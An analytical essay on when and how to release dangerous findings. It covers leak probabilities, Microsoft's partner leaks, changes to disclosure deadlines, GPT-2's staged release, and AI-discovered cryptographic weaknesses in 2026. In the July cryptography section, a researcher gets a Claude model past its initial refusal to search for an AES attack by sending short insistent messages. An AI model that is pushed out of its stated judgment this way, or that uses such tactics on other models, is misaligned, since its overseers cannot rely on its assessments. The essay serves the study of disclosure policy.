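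These rules would protect the institutes' relationship with the companies, which might otherwise stop cooperating. But other governments would learn about a dangerous capability only after release, when anyone could be using it. An institute could reduce that problem by sending a warning, such as "check your DNA suppliers' screening before June", without naming the model or giving its scores. The warning would reveal that something was coming, but a health ministry could act on it.

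### The arithmetic of leaks

Thurnherr points out that a leak becomes more likely as more people receive the information. If each of *n* readers independently leaks with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Readers | Chance of a leak if each leaks with probability 1% | If each leaks with probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

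Authors can easily undercount their readers. An author who tells 20 companies under TLP:AMBER, each of which tells ten employees, has 200 readers, not 20. The risk of a leak also adds to the risk that outsiders find the result themselves. If outsiders have a 22% chance of doing so within six months, telling 50 people who each have a 1% chance of leaking the result in that time raises the total chance that it gets out from 22% to 53%.

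Each added reader increases the risk of a leak by less than the one before. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking, the 51st adds about 0.6 percentage points to the total risk, but the 201st adds only about 0.13, because one of the first 200 has probably leaked already. An author who needs to tell 200 people therefore adds little risk by telling another 20, and would do better to prepare for a leak than to argue over the last few names.

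Some readers are more likely to leak than others. Suppose 49 of 50 readers each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and the other has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one of them leaks is 24%. Dropping the risky reader reduces it to 5%, while dropping 25 of the reliable ones reduces it only to 22%. So vetting can reduce the risk far more than shortening the list, provided it identifies the risky reader.

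### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

Microsoft has done this since 2008 through its Active Protections Program (MAPP). It tells selected security companies about flaws in its products shortly before it releases the patches, so they can protect their customers sooner. All of them sign a strict non-disclosure agreement, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group*.

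In March 2012, code for attacking a serious flaw in Windows appeared online. The researcher who found the flaw had given his work to a programme that buys such discoveries, and the programme denied leaking it. SecurityWeek reported that the code contained markers used by Microsoft's own security team, which pointed to one of Microsoft's partners. Microsoft's *Proof of Concept Code Available for MS12-020* (2012) confirmed that the partners had received details in advance. Its *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese partner, had broken its agreement. Microsoft expelled the company and tightened its own controls. A patch was already available when the code appeared, which limited the damage to customers who hadn't installed it.

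The suspected leak of 2025 did more harm and is harder to prove. A Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, at a competition in May. Microsoft notified its partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. ProPublica reported that, by Microsoft's account, Chinese hackers were exploiting SharePoint as early as 7 July. The company released a patch on 8 July, but it didn't fully fix the problem. The attackers targeted as many as 400 organisations, and experts thought a rogue partner was the most likely explanation, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft restricts access to its cyber early warning systems*.

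The attacks began 13 days after the first notice and a day before the patch. That timing is consistent with a leak from a partner, but also with a leak from elsewhere or an attacker who worked out the flaw after hearing about the competition. In 2012 the markers helped identify the source of the leak. A different watermark in each partner's copy might have done the same here, but not if someone had described the flaw by phone without sharing the copy.

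The programme's record suggests that 1% per reader is too pessimistic for a single finding. Assuming one round of notices a month, Microsoft had sent about 200 rounds by mid-2025. If just ten partners had each leaked 1% of the rounds, about 19 rounds would have leaked. The two cases described here amount to 1% of rounds across all partners. But many leaks may have gone unnoticed, because a government that receives a secret flaw has a strong reason to use it quietly. A single leak can also do enough harm to outweigh years of successful warnings.

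The formula also assumes that readers leak independently, but some may have to report to the same government. After the 2025 attacks, Microsoft limited what it sends to companies in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", which would include China, a spokesman said in OODA Loop's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws*. Even a company with honest staff can't promise full secrecy under such a law. If ten partners are all subject to it, expelling nine barely reduces the risk.

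Microsoft did not expel these companies. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that they now receive a general written description instead of working attack code. This seems a sensible compromise, though a description can still reveal where a flaw is, which may be what an attacker most needs to know. Expulsion would have left the companies' customers with less protection. In The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), the researcher Mei Danowski defended Microsoft's choice of VenusTech and NSFOCUS as partners. Both are among China's oldest security companies and have large businesses abroad, and she thought it reasonable to include them if they weren't under sanctions. Other experts told The Wire China that Chinese security companies are more willing than others to get involved in hacking operations.

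### Who gets left out

Most people who fail a check do so because they lack the evidence reviewers look for, not because they are under suspicion. A virologist at a new institute in a poor country may have no well-known employer, few publications in English and nobody a reviewer can phone. Carter and Butchello accept that tests of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the global South. A vetted list can then widen existing gaps, because the people on it publish the next paper and so look even more legitimate at the next check.

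The best reply from defenders of restricted access is that an open model isn't equally accessible to everyone, because running one takes expensive computers and skilled staff. If the developer hosts the model and provides an easy way to use it, a scientist with an ordinary laptop can do the same work. This argument is convincing for tools as long as access is cheap or free. It is weak when a scientist is refused a 20-page report, because reading a report takes no computing power.

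Flexible checks would help with documents as well as tools. Carter and Butchello would let applicants without the usual credentials offer a reasonable explanation instead, and one of their interviewees wanted a human reviewer rather than an automatic filter to decide. But human reviewers cost money, so a small laboratory that controls access to its own work will be tempted to accept only familiar email addresses. A shared platform could afford to review applicants more closely. The CEPI vaccine coalition plans something similar for its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, with tiered access for researchers, health officials and vaccine manufacturers worldwide.

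Flexibility also helps impostors, who can invent a reasonable explanation. For most tools and findings in the lower tiers, a few undeserving readers would do little harm, so reviewers should give unfamiliar applicants the benefit of the doubt. For instructions that could help start a pandemic, a single wrong decision could be disastrous, so the list has to stay short, but it doesn't have to consist of rich institutions. A developer could reserve places for public-health agencies in poorer regions, pay for their secure computers, and let rejected applicants appeal to someone who had no part in choosing the list.

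## How release is timed

When vetted readers see a finding first, someone has to decide when everyone else can see it. With a fixed deadline, the publication date is set in advance and does not change. With an event clock, publication happens after a particular event, usually the completion of a fix. In a stepped release, the finding comes out a little at a time, and a check before each step can stop the release.

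If release is set for a fixed date, that date can arrive before a fix is ready. If release waits for an event, it may never happen, particularly if the people responsible for the event are in no hurry. If release happens in steps, checking results between them is useless unless some result would stop the next step. Most rules in use therefore combine these methods, and people who report software flaws have the most experience doing so.

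### Ninety days to fix a flaw

Google's researchers practised coordinated disclosure for more than a decade, and let the company that made the software (the vendor) choose the publication date. Google Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used products, reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came. Vendors had little reason to hurry, because customers couldn't complain about flaws they didn't know about.

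Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, after which it would publish with or without a patch. Its figures for February 2015 to July 2025 cover 1,927 flaws. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) in a two-week grace period. The other 60 became public without a patch. One vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years. That change is large, but there is no comparison group, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

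The deadline restrains the researcher too. Someone who has promised 90 days can't publish on day ten out of annoyance with the vendor, and the vendor can't talk them into waiting an extra year. Exceptions weaken this restraint, so Google's Project Zero records them publicly. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reports five in 12 years. In the longest, the team withheld details of Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors, for 216 days. The limit drops to seven days if attackers are already using a flaw, and if someone else publishes the details, Project Zero does too.

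OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) takes the opposite default and sets no date for disclosure, because OpenAI expects AI to find more complex flaws that take longer to fix. The company keeps the right to publish. This policy is easier on the volunteers who maintain free software, but it recreates the conditions under which Google's researchers waited more than six months.

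### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

In April 2026, the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let people get anything from an online store for free. He was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. At that pace, about two dozen people would find the flaw in a 90-day window. Soon afterwards, another researcher agreed a five-day embargo with the groups that distribute Linux. Outsiders who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours, before any of those groups had a patch ready.

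In November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would cut its disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reduced the company's limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027.

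The two organisations disagree about what should happen after a patch. Project Zero used to wait another 30 days so that customers could install it. Silvanovich dropped this wait because attackers can now use a language model to work out the flaw from the patch almost at once. Anand did this in 30 minutes for React, a popular tool for building websites. The new rule counts time only from the day the flaw is reported.

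| When the patch arrives | Details public under the old rule | Under the rule since November 2026 | Under the rule from January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 30, before the patch |
| Day 85 | Day 115 | Day 90 | Day 30, before the patch |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 30 |

For now, a vendor that patches on day 20 gives its customers 70 days to install the patch, while one that patches on day 85 gives them five. Under the old rule, both vendors' customers had 30 days. The new rule therefore rewards faster patching, at least until the deadline drops to 30 days.

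Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, down from 45. Project Zero is probably right that the delay does little against a capable attacker. It may still stop people who would copy a published attack but wouldn't bother to build one.

Vendors told Silvanovich that tight deadlines could lead them to fix flaws with deadlines before worse flaws without them, and that companies with no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Anthropic's own figures give this worry some support. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. Many of the reports were recent, so that share should rise.

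Anthropic also admits that some serious flaws had passed its 90-day deadline without publication, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. Waiting may have been right in each case, but a maintainer who has seen one deadline pass without consequence will expect the same of the next. Project Zero's deadline works largely because the team has made few exceptions.

### Announcing a flaw before explaining it

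A researcher can reveal that a flaw exists long before giving the details. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced each report within about a week of sending it, naming the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025) explains that many of the flaws are in components that other companies build on. After a chip maker repairs its software, each phone maker that uses the chip must still add the repair to its own updates, and an early notice lets the phone maker know to ask for the repair.

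Willis denied that the notices would help attackers, since everyone already assumes that complex software has flaws. This argument was more plausible in 2025. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw in Apple's "Image Frameworks", reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. From this entry, an attacker with a team of AI agents can learn that a search there can succeed and how long they have before the details are due to be public.

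The risk seems worth taking when other companies have to prepare. It is harder to justify when the vendor delivers updates straight to users, and Willis conceded that such vendors might get unwelcome attention for problems only they can fix. Anthropic's public ledger protects the secret better because it reveals much less. Until the disclosure period ends, it lists a hash of each finding, some dates and a severity rating, but not the name of the project, so a phone maker can't learn from it that a repair is on the way.

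### When nobody can issue a patch

A disclosure deadline works because one company can fix the flaw and will look bad if it doesn't. If a model can help novices grow a virus, withholding the details for ninety days and then publishing them would put pressure on no one in particular. It would also give attackers the details when hospitals might have no defense.

Software disclosure policies already allow more flexible timing when flaws are harder to fix. Anthropic negotiates the disclosure date for flaws in critical infrastructure and for those that require changing a shared technical standard. If one weakness affects many projects, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* aims to give every maintainer the necessary information and support before the public learns of it. A general capability is a more extreme case because it may have no complete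 fix.

Waiting for an event can still work if people can tell when it has happened. Microsoft's protein-design team held back its paper until DNA companies had widely adopted the patches. For many capabilities, though, the event to watch is the spread of the capability. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, so a warning about one model is useful mainly until similar models are easy to obtain. If that will take about ten months, the author should find out what defenders can finish in that time, such as better screening of DNA orders, and tell them immediately. How long a perfect remedy would take matters much less.

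### GPT-2 in four sizes

The best-known example of releasing a model in steps is GPT-2, a program that continues any text a user gives it. In February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the trained model because of concerns about malicious use. It offered a much smaller one instead, as an experiment. OpenAI adopted "staged release" only in May, MIT Technology Review reported, although it later called this its original plan. The company meant to use what it learned from each size of the model to decide what to do with the next, according to a company report quoted by VentureBeat.

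| Release in 2019 | Parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) | Size relative to the full model | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | No score given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

Between steps, OpenAI talked to other laboratories and watched how people used the released models. Four research institutions also studied the full model while it was still private. Cornell University tested whether people believed the model's text, which produced the scores in the table. The Middlebury Institute examined the model's use by extremists, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas tried to detect text the model produced after further training.

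In a Cornell study, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, though some of the samples were hand-picked. Middlebury researchers showed that extra training could make the model write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI found no strong evidence of actual misuse, only some discussion of spam and phishing. It released the full model in November, partly because its text was only slightly more credible than the previous version's.

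OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but a detector that accurate can still be wrong about most of what it flags if machine-written text is rare. Suppose a website checks a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 written by people, so about five in six of its flags are wrong. OpenAI thought a usable system would probably have to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

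The institutions could study credibility, propaganda and detection with private copies. Only the search for real misuse required releasing the smaller models to the public. Its result is hard to interpret, because a competent spammer would not have told OpenAI, and the smaller models may have been too poor to be worth misusing.

The steps also did much less to limit access as other groups built similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a similar model five times as large. By November, others had released larger models. OpenAI continued anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

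Some critics thought GPT-2 had little worth withholding. A sarcastic post that Zeus News linked to described it as a language model with a "puffy press release" and said the world then "promptly lost its mind". Others thought its text was too hard to steer for propaganda. The two Brown students built their own copy of the model.

A more serious weakness is that OpenAI did not say what would make it stop the release. In August it wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use "could change" its plan, but not how much misuse that would take. If it had set a threshold in February, such as one confirmed propaganda campaign, outsiders could have judged whether the checks were meaningful. Still, nine months was a modest delay, and other laboratories adopted similar plans, which showed that competitors will sometimes follow an example.

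### An early-warning system for capabilities

In June 2024, a proposal for "coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities", which drew on interviews with 66 experts, tried to adapt the software practice to dangers that no vendor can patch. It was written for the United States and would work in four steps:

1. A finder discovers that a model has a dangerous ability. The finder can be the developer, a testing company, an independent researcher or a government evaluator.
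2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, preferably a government office that Congress creates for the purpose.
3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to the agency that leads on that kind of risk.
4. That agency brings together the defenders, such as DNA companies for a biological risk or power companies for a cyber risk, and they prepare before the public hears about it.

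In the proposal's example, a developer notices during training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The cybersecurity agency confirms this, and other agencies work with the developer to find and patch the weaknesses. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but it achieves very little.

That good outcome requires that attackers don't know about the ability or don't have a model with it. It also requires finders to report what they find, and the proposal gives several reasons they might not. A company may fear leaks or bad publicity. An independent researcher may not know whom to tell, or may have had to break the law to confirm the result, for example by making a banned substance.

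The proposal aims to give defenders as much time as possible, so the wait ends when they are prepared. But defenders can always prepare more, and an agency that has not finished has a reason to ask for another six months. A coordinator would need to set a release date at the start and make the defenders justify any extension.

No government appears to operate the whole system as of December 2026. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report some test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The nearest working example is Project Glasswing, which is run by a company, Anthropic, and covers only software flaws. Participating companies had to keep their findings inside the programme until May 2026, when Anthropic began to let them share findings with regulators, industry groups and the public, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic was also preparing to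 brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body, at the request of the governor of the Bank of England, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

Warnings shared by the companies reach some of the right people, but the companies decide what to pass on and to whom. A researcher at a rival company who discovers that a model can help with a pathogen has no equivalent way to pass on a warning, and a health ministry can't count on being told about the discovery.

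### How a restriction should end

A restriction without a review date tends to last because ending it takes effort. An official who releases a finding may be blamed if someone misuses it, but nobody blames the official if withholding it keeps someone from developing a vaccine. The people who would benefit from the finding often don't know what to ask for. After a few years, the person who understood the original danger may have left.

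The value of the restriction meanwhile declines. Suppose secrecy prevents harm of *B* a month for as long as nobody else has the finding, and does harm of *C* a month through lost research and preparation. At a constant rediscovery rate of *r* a year, the expected monthly benefit after *t* years is *B* × e^(−*rt*). Secrecy is worthwhile only while this benefit is greater than *C*, which is until *t* = ln(*B*/*C*)/*r*. The table uses the rate of 0.5 assumed earlier and the rate of 1.6 that duplicate reports to Samba might imply.

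| Initial benefit of secrecy | Time to release at 0.5 rediscoveries a year | At 1.6 rediscoveries a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twice its cost | 17 months | 5 months |
| Ten times its cost | 4 years 7 months | 17 months |

These dates are somewhat too early, because someone who rediscovers the finding may be harmless and tell no one. Nobody can measure *B* and *C* precisely, but a rough guess is enough to choose a first review date. A finding that others are likely to reproduce needs an early review date even if it is very dangerous.

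Several kinds of evidence should end a restriction. The clearest is that defenders have installed the fix, which may happen long after the vendor releases it. There is also little left to protect once someone else has published the same details or a freely downloadable model produces them on request. Repeated independent reports of the finding suggest that attackers have it too. If attackers are already using it, defenders usually need the details quickly, so Project Zero and Anthropic both cut their limits to seven days in such cases. New tests may also show that the danger was smaller than the author feared.

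A lack of known misuse is weaker evidence, because it may mean either that the finding is harmless or that the restriction is working. Reviewers should ask whether anyone had both the information and a way to misuse it, and whether they would have noticed if someone had misused it.

The review also needs a default for when the reviewers can't agree or never meet. Project Zero publishes its reports by default, even when a vendor refuses to fix the flaw. That suits software, where publishing a few unpatched flaws is acceptable because it makes other vendors fix theirs faster. It would be reckless for instructions that could help start a pandemic, because a missed meeting could release them. For those, the restriction should continue by default, but the custodian should have to publish a notice that the review is overdue, and a body outside the organisation should then be able to take over the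 decision.

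## How AI-found cryptographic weaknesses were released in 2026

It is hard to decide when to publish a flaw in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secure online. The same few algorithms run in a vast number of products. If the mathematics itself is weak, no single patch can fix it, and everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it, which can take years.

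AI models found weaknesses of this kind in 2026, and their developers released the findings under three different rules.

| Release | What AI had found | Who learned first | Head start | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Better attacks on HAWK, a proposed standard, and on a weakened form of AES, a very common cipher | HAWK's designers, the US government and industry partners | Four to eight weeks for HAWK's designers | Full papers, attack code and some of the model's reasoning |
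| November | A theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two new standards | Outside cryptographers and the US government | Two weeks for the cryptographers | Four papers with proofs |
| December | Weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet | The US government | Possibly months | A statement that names no algorithm and describes no method |

### July: HAWK and a weakened AES

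HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Large quantum computers could break most of the signature schemes in use today, so NIST, the American standards agency, has been running a public contest to find more replacements. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in that contest. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The person supervising the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

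The expected work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. A computer that does a billion steps a second would have needed about 585 years before the discovery and under five minutes after it. The larger versions are still impractical to break. The Hacker News (2026) puts the work for the middle size at 2¹⁵⁰ steps before the discovery and 2¹⁰⁸ after, which would still take a billion such computers about ten million years. But HAWK would now need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which removes much of its appeal.

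AES scrambles data by repeating the same operation, ten times in its most common form. Claude's attack works on a version with only seven repetitions and is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. An attacker would still need to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, so the attack is impractical even against this weakened version.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its findings in June and gave advance copies of its work to the US government and industry partners. It published the papers on 28 July and notified NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

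This is about as smooth as coordinated disclosure gets, mainly because nobody was using HAWK yet, so only its designers had to act. The delay was more useful for checking the results than for protecting users. Claude took about a week to find the AES attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. They could verify the HAWK attack much more easily, by running it. As AI produces more results that are hard to verify, embargoes may increasingly serve to catch mistakes.

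The riskiest material in the July release may have been the account of how Anthropic got the results. At first Claude refused to look for a better attack on AES because it thought the task was impossible. A researcher overcame this with a handful of short, misspelled messages insisting on new ideas, and Anthropic published the messages along with a record of Claude's reasoning. Someone who wants to break an algorithm that is in use could learn more from this account than from the attack on HAWK. They would still need a comparable model, and Anthropic had restricted access to the one it used.

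Anthropic ended its post by asking how researchers should respond if a model found a weakness with immediate effects in the real world.

### November: the lattice papers

A lattice is a repeating grid of points. Cryptographers use lattices with hundreds or thousands of dimensions because some problems on them seem too hard even for a quantum computer to solve. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic patterns that make the schemes more efficient.

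On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers based on work by unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind the two standards faster than any earlier method, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. The other three increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices.

An attack can be faster in theory but slower in practice. Suppose, with invented formulas, that an old attack takes 2^(*n*/4) steps on a key of size *n*, and a new one takes 2^((log₂ *n*)³). For a key of size 1,024, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the new attack is useless at that size. For a key of size 65,536, the old attack takes 2^16,384 steps and the new one only 2^4,096. A bank cares only about the result for the smaller key, but mathematicians care about the result for the larger one because it reveals a pattern that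 someone may learn to exploit better.

Outside reviewers estimated that the attack would take at least 10³⁰¹ quantum operations against the real standards, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Anthropic showed the work to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. Anthropic also sent drafts to the US government. Nobody had anything to patch, so the two weeks before publication mostly allowed time for an independent assessment, which came out on the same day as the papers.

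### How the secret turned into a scare

The secret began to come out after about ten days. On 25 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly withholding cryptographic "bombshells". thezvi thinks much of the early alarm came from people misreading Aaronson. On 26 November, *Nature* asked whether AI had cracked internet encryption, and made clear that this was a rumour. Aaronson then wrote that a coming breakthrough would not endanger systems in use, but by the weekend people were discussing something much worse.

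The most common version was that a company had found a fast way to factor large numbers, according to Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026). That would break RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods. Anthropic's papers had nothing to do with RSA.

Some people who knew about the work also leaked information. Three told Reuters that Anthropic was planning an announcement, and one person posted a hash of a paper's title that outsiders soon reversed. Three researchers who had reviewed the work described it to a reporter before publication, and their account appeared in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). All three researchers said the attack was completely impractical, so their leak probably did more good than harm.

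Many people blamed Anthropic. Elliot Glazer called the delay a "failed attempt at 'responsible disclosure'" that had caused unnecessary panic. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had a copy of the draft, publicly assured people that its findings did not affect the major cryptocurrencies. He later asked why that had been left to "random folks like me", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Some experts also told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic in boardrooms.

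Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, puts more of the blame on the commentators. She wishes everyone had waited for the disclosure, and points out that cryptographers already plan for algorithms to fail. That is fair criticism of people who spread claims they couldn't support, but it is less helpful to a bank's head of security, who couldn't know whether waiting was safe.

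Eurasia Review contrasts the episode with the handling of the asteroid 2024 YR4. In February 2025 the European Space Agency put the chance of an impact at 2.8%, and a week later had reduced it to 0.001%. It published each estimate with a date and an explanation. Astronomers can be more open than cryptographers because an announcement doesn't affect an asteroid's path, but a short dated notice would have been possible here too. Anthropic could have written that a paper was coming, that it concerned lattices, and that no system in use was at risk. Such a notice would have given competitors a hint about a result they were going to see within days anyway.

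By late November, Anthropic almost certainly knew about other weaknesses that did affect cryptography in use. A broad reassurance would therefore have been misleading, and one limited to "this paper" would have led people to ask about the others. Anthropic has not said whether this influenced its silence.

### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

The independent assessment came from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers that appeared online the day before the papers. Its members serve in a personal capacity and include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, and Yael Tauman Kalai and Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT. According to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), the group advises on how to disclose a break, tell those affected and plan for resilience.

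CIRG's launch made the scare worse. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the group's website at 3:30 a.m. without any findings. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday. Weis then explained that CIRG was not an Anthropic group and that he had not meant to hint at anything.

CIRG found that the lattice attack "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards", though it expects the attack to improve. It recommended four things:

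- Organisations should continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, meaning algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, because the systems they use now are much easier for a quantum computer to break.
- They should choose the highest security level that each application can support.
- They should combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems in which they can replace any one scheme quickly.
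- NIST and similar bodies should standardise more alternatives, even at some cost in efficiency.

Several members had received the work from Anthropic in advance, and some specialise in lattices. The lattice specialists were well qualified to judge the attack, but they also had professional reasons to want lattice-based cryptography to withstand it. The last recommendation suggests this did not bias the assessment, since a group protecting its own field would be unlikely to ask for more competitors. More importantly, the papers and proofs are public, so other cryptographers can check the assessment.

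CIRG has no evident power beyond advising. Its website does not explain how it will choose cases, how it will publish its findings or whether it has any formal authority, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'*. It depends on companies to bring it their results. Its published assessment covers the lattice papers, which were easy to release openly, but not the weaknesses that the companies have kept secret.

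### December: weaknesses without names

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, warned everyone who owns, runs or supplies national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography (NSA 2026). In a joint statement with two other government offices, it said recent AI advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use.

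Many readers assumed that this was about the lattice papers, but Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* quotes a US official as saying that it concerned a different discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed this on 5 December in a joint statement published by OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported these promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

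The next day, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had been talking privately to the government since the summer. He wrote that they had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

By then, official statements, anonymous reports and guesses had become hard to tell apart.

| Claim | Status on 6 December 2026 |
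|---|---|
| AI found mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography now in use | OpenAI, Anthropic, and American and British officials all confirm this |
| The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards | OpenAI and Anthropic say so, but outsiders cannot check |
| The NSA asked companies to pause this research | Several news organisations report it from unnamed sources |
| Every company that the NSA asked did pause | Unknown |
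| The weaknesses concern RSA or elliptic curves | Outsiders have inferred this, and neither company has confirmed it |
| A company broke RSA-2048 or found a fast way to factor large numbers | Rumour, with no public evidence |

Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but said it posed no immediate danger, according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises reporting that the NSA requested the pause before the public rumours began and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency.

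The weekend's rumours were wrong in their details, but AI companies were holding back discoveries about cryptography in use. This weakens the claim that there was nothing to worry about. It doesn't show that the people who spread the rumours knew anything, because a vague enough claim about a secretive company has a good chance of being partly true.

The more dangerous findings also stayed secret much longer than the lattice work. They seem to have remained mostly within a few companies and agencies for months. The lattice work went to academics at many institutions, who knew that publication was close and had colleagues eager to discuss it. Companies can evidently keep this kind of secret by telling few people, but that also limits how many people can check the findings.

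### What followed the warning

The government had started to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography before any of this became public. In June, President Trump ordered an accelerated nationwide migration (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, 2026). The NSA's own standards for national security systems also had a 1 January deadline (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). The December warning therefore asked many organisations to speed up work they were already supposed to be doing.

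Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies quickly supported it. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and would move their critical systems earlier.

Few organisations can move that fast. Some devices have their cryptography built into the hardware, so their owners may have to replace the whole device. The NSA wants systems that can't be fixed immediately to be isolated and monitored, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

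Migration also cannot protect data that somebody has already copied. Spies collect encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later. For example, a hospital might send a patient's records over the internet in 2026 and switch to new cryptography in 2028. If an attacker recorded the original transmission, publishing a practical attack on the old cryptography in 2030 could still expose those records. There may therefore be a reason to keep the details of a serious encryption flaw secret long after everyone has installed the fix.

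### What the defences gave away

OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the affected algorithms, but their statement and the official advice narrow the possibilities:

1. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they are not programming mistakes.
2. They do not affect the post-quantum standards, which rules out the lattice schemes that NIST has adopted.
3. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography. That mainly replaces the methods that computers use to sign messages and agree on secret keys, which today usually means RSA or elliptic curves.

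The investor Nic Carter had worked out most of this on the day of the NSA's warning. According to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), he suggested that either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves, or the NSA was broadly worried about the lattice result. The companies' later statement made the second explanation unlikely.

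On 3 December, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. This could be a clue, but Google had already raised concern about elliptic curves in March by sharply lowering its estimate of the quantum computer needed to break them. The companies may also have been acting on the public warning without knowing more than Carter did.

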